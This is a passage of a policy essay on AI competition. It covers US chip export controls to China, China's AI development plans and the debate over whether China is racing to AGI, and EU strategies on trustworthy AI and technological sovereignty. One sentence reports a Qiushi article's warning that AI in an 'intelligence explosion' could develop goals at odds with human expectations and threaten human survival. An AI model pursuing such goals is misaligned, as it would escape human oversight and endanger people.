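In October 2022, weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the start of a progressive expansion of controls, "albeit in fits and starts", to limit the compute that Chinese companies could get for frontier models. American firms lost sales so that the country could widen its lead, as the new doctrine implied they should. In January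 2025 Biden's officials went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it. They were concerned with the world market, and Sacks complained that regulators had treated diffusion as "a dirty word" when it was how technology companies win.

The next dispute was over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the American limits. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked its sale, then allowed it again. Krishnan defended the sales on 16 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). "We're not giving them our best," he said, adding that China wasn't getting large numbers of the chips either. He contrasted the H20 with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a million of which Elon Musk planned to be using by early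 2026. He also said that limited exports helped American firms defend their market share against Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

Krishnan's two points are hard to reconcile. If the exported chips are too few and too weak to narrow the American lead, they probably can't hold much of the Chinese market either. The government's cut of the export sales was also a small setback by either measure, because, as Axios pointed out, it left American companies with less money to build with.

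The H200 is a more powerful chip, from the generation before Blackwell. Trump said after a summit with Xi in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department's export control office set the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026 officials have considered applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, where before they had presumed that the answer was no. An exporter has to certify that:

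- the sales will not delay any order from an American customer;
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units of the product as customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer makes the H200, and the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

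The bureau said it wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a far lower standard than Sullivan's, since any lead would meet it. The limit of one chip for China to every two for the United States is more demanding, and is a rare example of a ratio in an American rule. But officials apply it to one product at a time, and it excludes the chips that China makes for itself, so it does not set the size of the overall lead. The same document justifies the policy as necessary to maintain American "technological superiority".

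Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved licences for about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures on 19 November. The total is close in number, though not in computing power, to the million chips Krishnan had cited to show how far ahead a single American company would be. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so the figures count chips licensed for sale rather than chips delivered.

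Three days before the committee released those figures, the administration had instead tightened export controls. The existing controls on shipments had not stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

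Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of how much calculation chips can do. The January rule allows chips that score just under 21,000 each, so about 570 of the most powerful ones would reach the threshold. The bureau had approved more than 250 times that many chips for Tencent alone. Both rules work through licences rather than flat bans. Even so, an official who cared only about the lead would be unlikely to have approved Tencent's chips, and one who cared only about market share would have no reason to restrict the data centres, because an Nvidia chip in Malaysia counts towards Sacks's 80% regardless of who rents it.

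In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States is committed both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten the country's security. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

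Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The wish for good relations with China apparently influenced the timing of export decisions, although no official includes such relations in a measure of victory.

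### Whether dependence protects the lead

Defenders of chip sales say the government can pursue market share without giving up the lead. They argue that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia does not buy from Huawei, so Huawei earns less and improves more slowly, while Nvidia has more to spend on its next chip. Krishnan made the point about Huawei in reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had argued that selling even older chips is counterproductive, because they help Chinese companies improve models that then compete with American ones. If Amodei is right, chip sales can also reduce the American share of the market for AI models.

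*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, makes the fullest case for selling. Its central claim is that "preserving America's technological edge requires winning global market share through trade". It argues that controls will hurt China less and America more as Chinese substitutes improve. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until that November, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but that does not make the argument wrong.

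Licence applications suggest that Chinese companies still depend on American chips. Exporters applied to send them 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Some of those requests may have been speculative, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. But this evidence also complicates the defenders' case. If Chinese companies want the H200 because they cannot get anything as good at home, each one they receive probably adds to China's compute, as in the second row of the table, and narrows the American lead.

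The Chinese government's behaviour is even harder to reconcile with the argument. In September 2025 it told the country's technology giants to stop buying Nvidia chips. Deliveries of the H200 were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the first shipments reached the two companies in August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By November some 600,000 were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

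On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three days later Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers as they tried to build their own chip stack. Since the applications covered 3.4 million chips, it seems more likely that Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government did not want the companies to become dependent. American officials had publicly explained their policy of making China dependent, which needs China's cooperation to work.

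*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that homemade chips "corner the China market", while Bessent thought that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". Both could be right, because weaker chips can dominate a market if the government keeps stronger ones out. China would then have less compute than it could have bought, and the American lead would grow even as American chipmakers lost market share. How long that lasts depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers improve with their home market largely to themselves, which Krishnan wanted to prevent by selling American chips there.

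## What China's plans set out to reach

China's reluctance to rely on American chips fits its government's published plans. These plans contain more dates and figures than the American documents, and almost none of the figures depends on beating another country. But the State Council described AI as an international contest in 2017, eight years before the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race". Both sides of the debate over whether China is racing can therefore cite the plans as support.

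### Three steps to 2030

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017) was China's first national strategy devoted to AI. The State Council sent it to every province and ministry with instructions to carry it out. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, translate one of its opening claims as "AI has become a new focus of international competition."

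The State Council wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage", but it was frank about the starting point. China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patented inventions, and it lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan sets out three steps:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Level with advanced countries | Some technologies and uses world-leading | World-leading overall |
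| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of AI laws, and the ability to assess AI's safety | A more complete system of laws and norms |

The industry targets are absolute, so any number of countries could reach an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, which was about $148 billion when the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017) announced the figure in English. China could also hit that target and still be far behind. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all American companies, plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Spending is not the same as output, but the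 gap shows that a fixed target is a poor measure of a country's rank once its rivals have grown.

The plan names no rival country and refers only to "the world's major developed countries". A lecture for China's legislators, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, lists six with national AI strategies: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Russia. The State Council expected mostly domestic benefits. It hoped for a new cycle of growth lasting a decade or more, better public services, social stability, stronger defences and the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the Communist Party's phrase for its long-term national goal.

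The State Council also ordered yearly and mid-term evaluations of progress. It treated 2030 as a milestone, describing the third step as laying a foundation for China to become a leading innovative nation and an economic power.

### One centre or several

The plan's best-known goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030, literally "world main (or major) AI innovation centre". Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", and its nouns usually look the same in the singular and the plural, so a translator has to decide whether the State Council meant one important centre among several or the single most important one.

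Creemers and colleagues translated the goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", which only one country can be. The government's own English announcement uses "a global innovation center", and Zhang (2017), in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*, a report for the state-run China Daily, uses "an innovation center". Xinhua, the state news agency, has used both readings in a single article, *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024), which begins with "a major global AI innovation center" and later uses "the world's major AI innovation center". CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* gives the plan's aim as making China "the world's leading AI power", which is stronger than any of these.

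The Chinese words for "world" and "major", 世界主要, also appear near the beginning of the Chinese text, in the phrase that Creemers and colleagues translate as "the world's major developed countries". Since there are several such countries, this suggests that "a major centre" is at least as good a translation as "the primary centre", although the officials who wrote the English announcement had reasons to sound modest to foreigners.

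Other phrases in the plan are also ambiguous. Several countries can reach a "world-leading level", and the "first echelon" of AI industries, which China aimed to enter by 2020, can also have more than one member. But the State Council also wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology by 2030, and in war only one side can hold the high ground. The translators seem to have had doubts about the word "lead", since the title of their commentary, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), has it in quotation marks.

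China's technology goals are positional, because a country can be world-leading only by comparison with others. They are less exclusive than American "dominance", since China and the United States could both be in the front rank in 2030, but only one of them could be dominant.

### How the first two steps turned out

One of the State Council's targets for 2025 was for some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level. By the State Council's own account, China had already met that target in 2017, since the plan describes Chinese speech and image recognition as leading the world at that time.

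Later achievements are a better test. An essay in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, says two Chinese models from 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched the performance of leading Western models. It also says DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have set the world standard for open models. China had therefore probably achieved what the State Council asked for by 2025, at least in software.

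The State Council listed high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, and they were still one after the 2020 and 2025 deadlines. The 2020 step called for landmark results in core devices, high-end equipment and basic software. Yet DeepSeek trained R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on Nvidia chips built to comply with American export limits. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found that even Chinese engineers who cheered R1 online noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

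The economic results also seem to have fallen short. AI was supposed to be the main force behind China's industrial upgrading by 2025. In August of that year, the State Council set 2030 as the date for the AI-based economy to become a major engine of growth. This newer goal is more modest, which suggests that officials did not think they had reached the earlier one. The government has been working on a general AI law since 2023 and still had none in 2025, although the plan's legal target was only a first version of a legal system.

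The output figures are the easiest targets to adjust, although they look the most exact. The State Council did not define the "core" AI industry or say which businesses count as "related" to it. A carmaker that adds a voice assistant might belong to one group, both or neither, so an official who wanted to meet the targets could widen the definition.

### Adoption and the "intelligent" society

Premier Li Qiang introduced a new programme, "AI Plus", in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council issued a set of opinions on how to carry it out. (Despite the name, opinions of this kind are instructions to lower levels of government.) Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* summarises the targets:

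- by 2027, more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users;
- by 2030, more than 90% adoption, with the "intelligent economy" a major engine of growth;
- by 2035, a China that has fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

The first two goals are absolute, and each has a measure, a level and a date, like Kennedy's Moon landing. They are harder to check than a landing because 70% could refer to people, companies or devices. The 2035 goal has a date but no measure, so nobody could tell by the end of that year whether Chinese society had become intelligent enough to meet it.

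Adoption is a different goal from building the best model. A hospital that uses a good Chinese model to read scans counts towards the 90% even if a better American model exists. Transformer reports that the AI Plus opinions do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that their most urgent purpose is to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, also sees an emphasis on domestic use, but adds that officials want to be able to "monitor and steer" that use. He calls the competition a "war for AI supremacy", although few of the targets he has in mind would require China to lead the world in AI.

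The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's most important planning document, sets the country's economic priorities for 2026 to 2030 and includes general AI as a small and cautious goal. According to Transformer, the plan commits the government to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government could do that for five years without developing general AI, so the commitment falls well short of the "racing to and acquiring" that an American congressional commission recommended in 2024.

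### Self-reliance

In recent speeches on technology, Chinese leaders have repeatedly stressed self-reliance. In February 2026 Xi Jinping visited an information technology park in Beijing on his first inspection tour of the year and said the visit had increased his confidence in Chinese innovation, according to People's Daily's *Sci-tech innovation* (2026). In July he told a meeting of the country's leading scientists that the new five-year plan covered a critical phase, and urged faster progress towards "high-level self-reliance and strength" in science and technology. Global Times' *'Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026) presents those remarks alongside recent successes such as DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

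Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the scientists that he wanted to mobilise resources nationwide for breakthroughs in core technologies and to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

Self-reliance is formally an absolute goal, which China would reach once Chinese companies could supply everything that Chinese AI needs, regardless of what anyone else could do. In practice, what Chinese AI needs depends partly on foreign companies, because a Chinese chip that is good enough for a laboratory in 2026 will not be good enough in 2030 if foreign chips are then ten times as fast. China would also have to keep working to stay self-reliant, since each new generation of chips needs new machines and materials.

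The goal explains why Beijing withheld approval for the Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong, a policy that would look self-defeating if Beijing mainly wanted the most computing power as soon as possible.

Xi has used gentler language with foreign audiences. In a 2018 letter to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called AI an opportunity that also raised new problems of law, security, employment and ethics, which countries should explore together, according to Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. When he first attended in person, in July 2026, he said that no single country should monopolise AI, according to South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026). He was speaking in support of China's proposals for world AI governance, but the remark also describes a competitive aim, since a government can badly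 want to stop its rival from winning without expecting to win itself.

### AI for the armed forces

In the military part of its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. It encouraged strong civilian research teams to join major defence projects. It also wanted civilian and military laboratories to share research results with each other, a policy known as civil-military integration.

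Chinese officials use the word 智能化, awkwardly translated as "intelligentisation", for transforming something with AI. Applied to war, it suggests forces that use AI throughout, in planning as well as in weapons. But in the plan, the State Council also applied the word to factories and courts, so the word alone does not imply a contest.

The plan sets military aims without naming a rival, a level to reach or a separate deadline. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, Pete Hegseth demanded "military AI dominance" and expected a race for the foreseeable future. This difference in wording may matter less than it seems, because an army's AI is good enough only if it can cope with the opponent's, while a hospital's AI can be good enough whatever hospitals abroad are using. A government that sets out to strengthen its defences with AI has therefore set a relative goal, even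 if it names no opponent.

### The argument that the race is American

The best-known case against the race story comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, the Wire China essay, which the Cambridge professor wrote with the independent researcher Kristy Loke after the White House published its Action Plan in 2025. They accept that the two countries compete. They deny that China is trying to reach AGI first, for four main reasons:

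1. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, and think that current methods are a promising but probably inadequate route to it.
2. The top leadership has not made AGI a national priority, and may not even regard it as desirable.
3. The government's large programmes aim at adoption, which it hopes will move the economy away from cheap exports.
4. There is no sign of a state project for AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

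On this account, American companies are racing each other to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that these companies cite a Chinese threat when they want more power stations, fewer state laws or access to copyrighted data.

Transformer notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer also notes that OpenAI's suggestions to the White House for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

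Evidence of this kind is a good reason to check the story, because it shows that companies had a motive to promote it. But a company can profit from a true warning, so this evidence can't show that the story is false. The four reasons above are more relevant to the question.

Transformer also points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably need. It adds that China's main economic planning agency, writing in the People's Daily, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries did compete over electricity, but opening the first power station did not decide which of them came out ahead.

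These accounts are less independent than they look. Transformer drew much of its article from a paper that the article's author was writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar view of China and also cites that paper on how the race story spread.

### The contrary evidence

The 2017 plan itself contains some of the evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. A technical annex on basic theory lists research on mathematical models for general AI. The plan also calls for hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. These are two research topics among dozens, but the State Council approved them five years before ChatGPT's release. Official interest in general AI therefore did not begin as a reaction to American companies.

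Local governments have gone further. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes "AGI initiatives" in the capital of Hubei province that expose AI systems to real-world problems and so support what it calls "China's march to general AI". This fits what Transformer reports from the other side of the argument, that several prominent Chinese scientists think general AI will need a body, or at least experience of the physical world, and doubt that ever larger language models will be enough. If they are right, anyone looking only for enormous data centres would miss a Chinese effort to build AGI.

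Chinese companies are the clearest exception to the claim that nobody in China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim at superintelligence, and cites a report that its chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. By late 2026, some Chinese laboratory leaders were also discussing recursive self-improvement, using AI systems to help build better ones. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the same post, jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

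Spending is the hardest evidence to interpret, because low spending could reflect either a lack of interest in the race or a lack of resources. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The Chinese government could presumably have found Zhipu more money if it believed that the first AGI would decide the future balance of power. But Brookings attributes China's different approach partly to limited access to computing power and capital. If chips became plentiful, a country that had chosen to focus on adoption would keep doing so, whereas a country held back by shortages would speed up.

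The storage of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong is a partial test of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, and the result supports it. Beijing could have eased the chip shortage and decided not to. This is strong evidence against a sprint to AGI in the next year or two. It is weaker evidence against a longer contest, because a government might give up compute now to have its own supply later.

Chinese state media do compare China's position in AI with that of the United States. Liu and Widder describe how Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead with the United States following. Another article on Xinhua's website said the model had destroyed the illusion that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Editors at a state agency would have little reason to announce that China had taken the lead if the government did not care about rank. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar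 Di goes further and borrows the slogan "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's strategy for winning the civil war.

The Chinese discussion of superintelligence is as much about danger as about victory. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview between a People's Daily commentator and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In June a group at Fudan University published Yang (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The most authoritative warning came on 16 November in an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. According to jacquesthibs, the warning was that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call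 for slower AI development, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion.

A government that took this warning seriously might avoid a race to superintelligence, or it might decide it had to build superintelligence first, and safely. American officials have heard similar warnings and mostly drawn the second conclusion.

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "race" for two claims. The first is that China is competing for a high rank in AI, which it plainly has been since at least 2017. The second is that its government is trying to be first to AGI. This claim has much weaker support, and the import policy counts against it. Ó hÉigeartaigh set out to refute the second claim, and his argument succeeds, but it gives no reason to doubt the first.

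### What official texts can settle

Published plans are good evidence of what the central government has told its officials to do. A provincial governor who reads the AI Plus opinions, for example, learns that Beijing wants more AI adoption. Local governments do act on such instructions, as Shanghai did when it issued its own measures within about three months of the 2017 plan. If Beijing wanted the whole bureaucracy to pursue AGI, it would have to tell officials so, and documents like these would probably contain some trace of it.

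If China's public documents don't mention a secret project, that is only weak evidence that none exists. The State Council marked the 2017 plan for public release, which it would not need to do unless it withheld other documents. Military aims are the most likely to be in the withheld documents. The Soviet Union ran a Moon programme for years and then denied having had one, and a small project would leave fewer traces.

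The texts also cover only part of what happens in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all policy comes from Xi, that scientists and advisers help shape it, and that companies respond to official pressure without being fully under Beijing's control. Alibaba can pursue AGI while the State Council pursues adoption, so a foreign government that watches only one of them will misunderstand China.

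How the government uses its chips would reveal more about its goals than new wording in a plan. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong and gave most of them to one or two laboratories, even a cautious observer would have to reconsider what those goals are.

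## What the European Union and the United Kingdom say they want

China can refuse American chips because Chinese companies make some of their own. European governments have fewer alternatives, and the European Union (EU) increasingly treats this as its main problem in AI. In 2018 the EU wanted to lead the world in ethical AI, but by 2026 it was at least as concerned that a foreign government or company could switch off technology it relies on. The government of the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, still talks about winning, but in its plans it seeks only a stake in the most advanced AI.

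### Leading in trustworthy AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and manages the common budget, but the member states control far more public money. The Commission's strategies therefore mix its own promises with requests to governments and companies. Its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set the goal of making Europe "the world-leading region for developing and deploying cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI".

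Only one region can lead the world, so Europe could meet this goal only by getting ahead of every other region. But adjectives such as "ethical" changed what it had to lead in. A region with weaker models could still come first in ethical AI, depending on who defined "ethical", and the Commission planned to help define it. It had asked a group of experts for ethics guidelines, which it hoped to use to "set global ethical standards".

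The European Commission hoped that good rules would help build an AI industry, whereas the White House, in its 2025 plan, expected a large industry to bring influence over standards. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Commission argued that people have to trust AI before they will use it, and that rules protecting their rights would give them that trust. It also argued that companies would innovate more readily if they knew what the law required. It called the result an "ecosystem of trust" and described building it as "a policy objective in itself". In *Shaping Europe's digital future*, published the same day, it said Europe could become a world leader in AI systems that "can be safely used and applied".

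This is a reason to expect Europeans to use more AI, but they could just as well use American AI that complies with European rules. The argument also depends on the rules being clear. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. The White Paper had promised that regulation would speed up the uptake of AI, but the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) reported feedback that uncertainty and a lack of guidance about the act were "slowing down AI uptake". Much of the act did not yet apply, so it was too early to say that the theory had failed.

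The early documents also contained the ideas that later became dominant. In 2018 the Commission said that European investment in AI was "low and fragmented" compared with the United States and China. It wanted public and private investment to total at least €20 billion from 2018 to 2020, and then to rise to €20 billion a year over the following decade. According to the White Paper, investors put about €3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America.

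The 2018 plan also mentions "strategic autonomy in AI", and the White Paper mentions "technological sovereignty", but both phrases appear in passages about investment and infrastructure, well below the headline goals. Independence became more important over the next six years.

### A race that is "far from over"

At a summit of governments and AI companies in Paris in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe was late to the AI race. She said the race was "far from over" and global leadership was "still up for grabs" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

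Her first reason was that the frontier of the technology is constantly moving, so a latecomer can still catch up. This also means that any leader, including a European one, could be overtaken, and that the race has no natural end. Her second reason was that most of the economy had barely begun to use AI. European manufacturers have data and know-how that software companies lack, and she argued that Europe "can truly lead the race" in adoption.

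Like Kennedy, von der Leyen looked for a contest that her side could win. Kennedy set a test and a date for his, but von der Leyen did not say what share of European firms should be using AI, or by when. Her overall goal, for Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", was also looser than the one from 2018. So few continents have a large AI industry that Europe could already claim to have met it.

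DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had replaced safety as the main concern of EU leaders. It quoted French president Emmanuel Macron's promise to simplify Europe's rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Von der Leyen's speech only partly fits that description, because she promised to cut red tape but also defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people and argued that safety was in the interest of business. Two months later the Commission called the safety and quality of European AI "a selling point for European providers". Europe had wanted to lead in trustworthy AI, but it now treated trustworthiness mainly as a way to sell its products.

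The speech is best remembered for announcing €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen added €50 billion through a new programme called InvestAI. According to DFRLab, the companies planned to spend their share over five years. If the public money were spent over the same period, the total would be €40 billion a year, twice the 2018 target but a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

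### What Europe counts

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, turned the speech into a programme. It repeats that the race is far from over and says the EU is determined to be "a global leader" in AI, a position that several countries could hold. The plan and related documents also give figures for Europe that anyone can follow.

| Measure | Where Europe stood | Target |
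|---|---|---|
| AI investment | €3.2 billion in 2016 | €200 billion, with no final year in the announcement |
| Public computing sites | 13 "AI Factories" chosen by April 2025, 19 by June 2026 | Up to five much larger "gigafactories" |
| Data-centre capacity | Behind the United States and China in 2025 | At least triple by 2030 to 2032, and enough for Europe's needs by 2035 |
| Firms using AI | 13.5% in 2024 | At least 75% using AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030 |

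The last target comes from an earlier EU law, the Digital Decade programme of 2022. Companies that use cloud storage but no AI count towards the target, so the EU could reach 75% while most of its companies still didn't use AI.

An AI Factory is a public supercomputing centre that also offers data, training and advice, mainly to researchers and young companies. The largest have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips. Each gigafactory would have more than 100,000, which the Commission considers enough to train the next generation of frontier models. Five gigafactories would have roughly half a million chips in total, about half as many as Elon Musk had planned to be using by early 2026.

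The gigafactories are also late. The Commission planned to invite formal bids by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 it was still "about to" do so. By then it described each site as having the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced chips, a lower number than before. Newer chips may explain the drop, since the later figure measures performance and the earlier one counted processors.

The data-centre target is the nearest thing to an endpoint in the EU's plans, because it sets a condition that Europe could reach and a year for reaching it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the tripling of capacity a firmer date of 2030 in a reply to the European Parliament (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, 2026). The goal of meeting Europe's "needs" by 2035 is harder to check, because those needs will depend on how many people use AI by then and how much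 computing each use takes, and the action plan offers no estimate. If adoption succeeds as von der Leyen hopes, meeting the target will require more capacity.

These are all absolute goals, like China's industry targets, so Europe could meet them and still fall behind other countries. The Commission doesn't say how far behind Europe could fall and still call itself a leading AI continent.

The figures also don't measure ownership. An American company that builds a data centre near Frankfurt adds to European capacity, and a German factory that rents an American model adds to European adoption. Most of the chips in the gigafactories will probably be American, given Nvidia's share of the market. Europe could therefore reach every number in the table and still depend more on foreign technology than before.

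The *Apply AI Strategy*, which followed in October 2025, tries to prevent this by encouraging firms and public bodies to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, and to choose AI built on European products. The Commission committed about €1 billion to the strategy, across sectors from healthcare to defence. It also promised an observatory to measure the effects and said it would later propose a target for AI investment. Officials had only just developed a method for measuring such investment, with help from the OECD, seven years after the first €20 billion target.

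Both strategies of 2025 mention artificial general intelligence. The action plan says the next frontier models are expected to be a step towards it, and the European Commission defines it in the later strategy as AI "capable of performing any cognitive task that humans can". Neither document describes reaching it as the end of the race. The Commission wants European models to have the most advanced capabilities and plans a "Frontier AI Initiative" and competitions to develop them. It does not call for Europe to reach artificial general intelligence first.

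The military language changed more sharply. The White Paper expressly left out military uses of AI. In 2025 the Commission wrote of an expectation that frontier models could "deliver strategic and military superiority", which is close to the American argument for winning. But it drew a more limited conclusion, that Europe should have its own secure computers for training defence models.

### Being able to do without others

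On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of measures on technological sovereignty. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" the critical technologies on which Europe's economy, security and society rest, while reducing dependence on outsiders. According to the Commission, the EU relies on foreign providers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, and three American companies hold more than 70%. The EU makes about a tenth of the world's chips.

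Sovereignty in this sense is a different goal from winning, because many countries could be sovereign at once but only one can be dominant. A country can also lead without being sovereign. The United States leads in AI chips, but it relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer to make its best ones.

In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen says Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals running, energy grids stable and services secure. This suggests testing for dependence by asking what would stop working if a foreign supplier withdrew.

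AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reported on the European Parliament's debate about the package on 16 June. Its examples of risky dependence were sanctions and an export ban on Anthropic's models, both recently imposed by the United States, an ally of Europe. David Sacks's test for an American victory was 80% of the world's compute. The Commission gives a similar percentage for Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers and calls that reliance a strategic liability.

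One of the laws in the package, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, would give officials a way to assess sovereignty. It sets out four levels of assurance for cloud services. The level depends on:

- who controls the software and the supply chain;
- where the provider processes data from AI models;
- where the equipment and staff are;
- how good the cybersecurity is.

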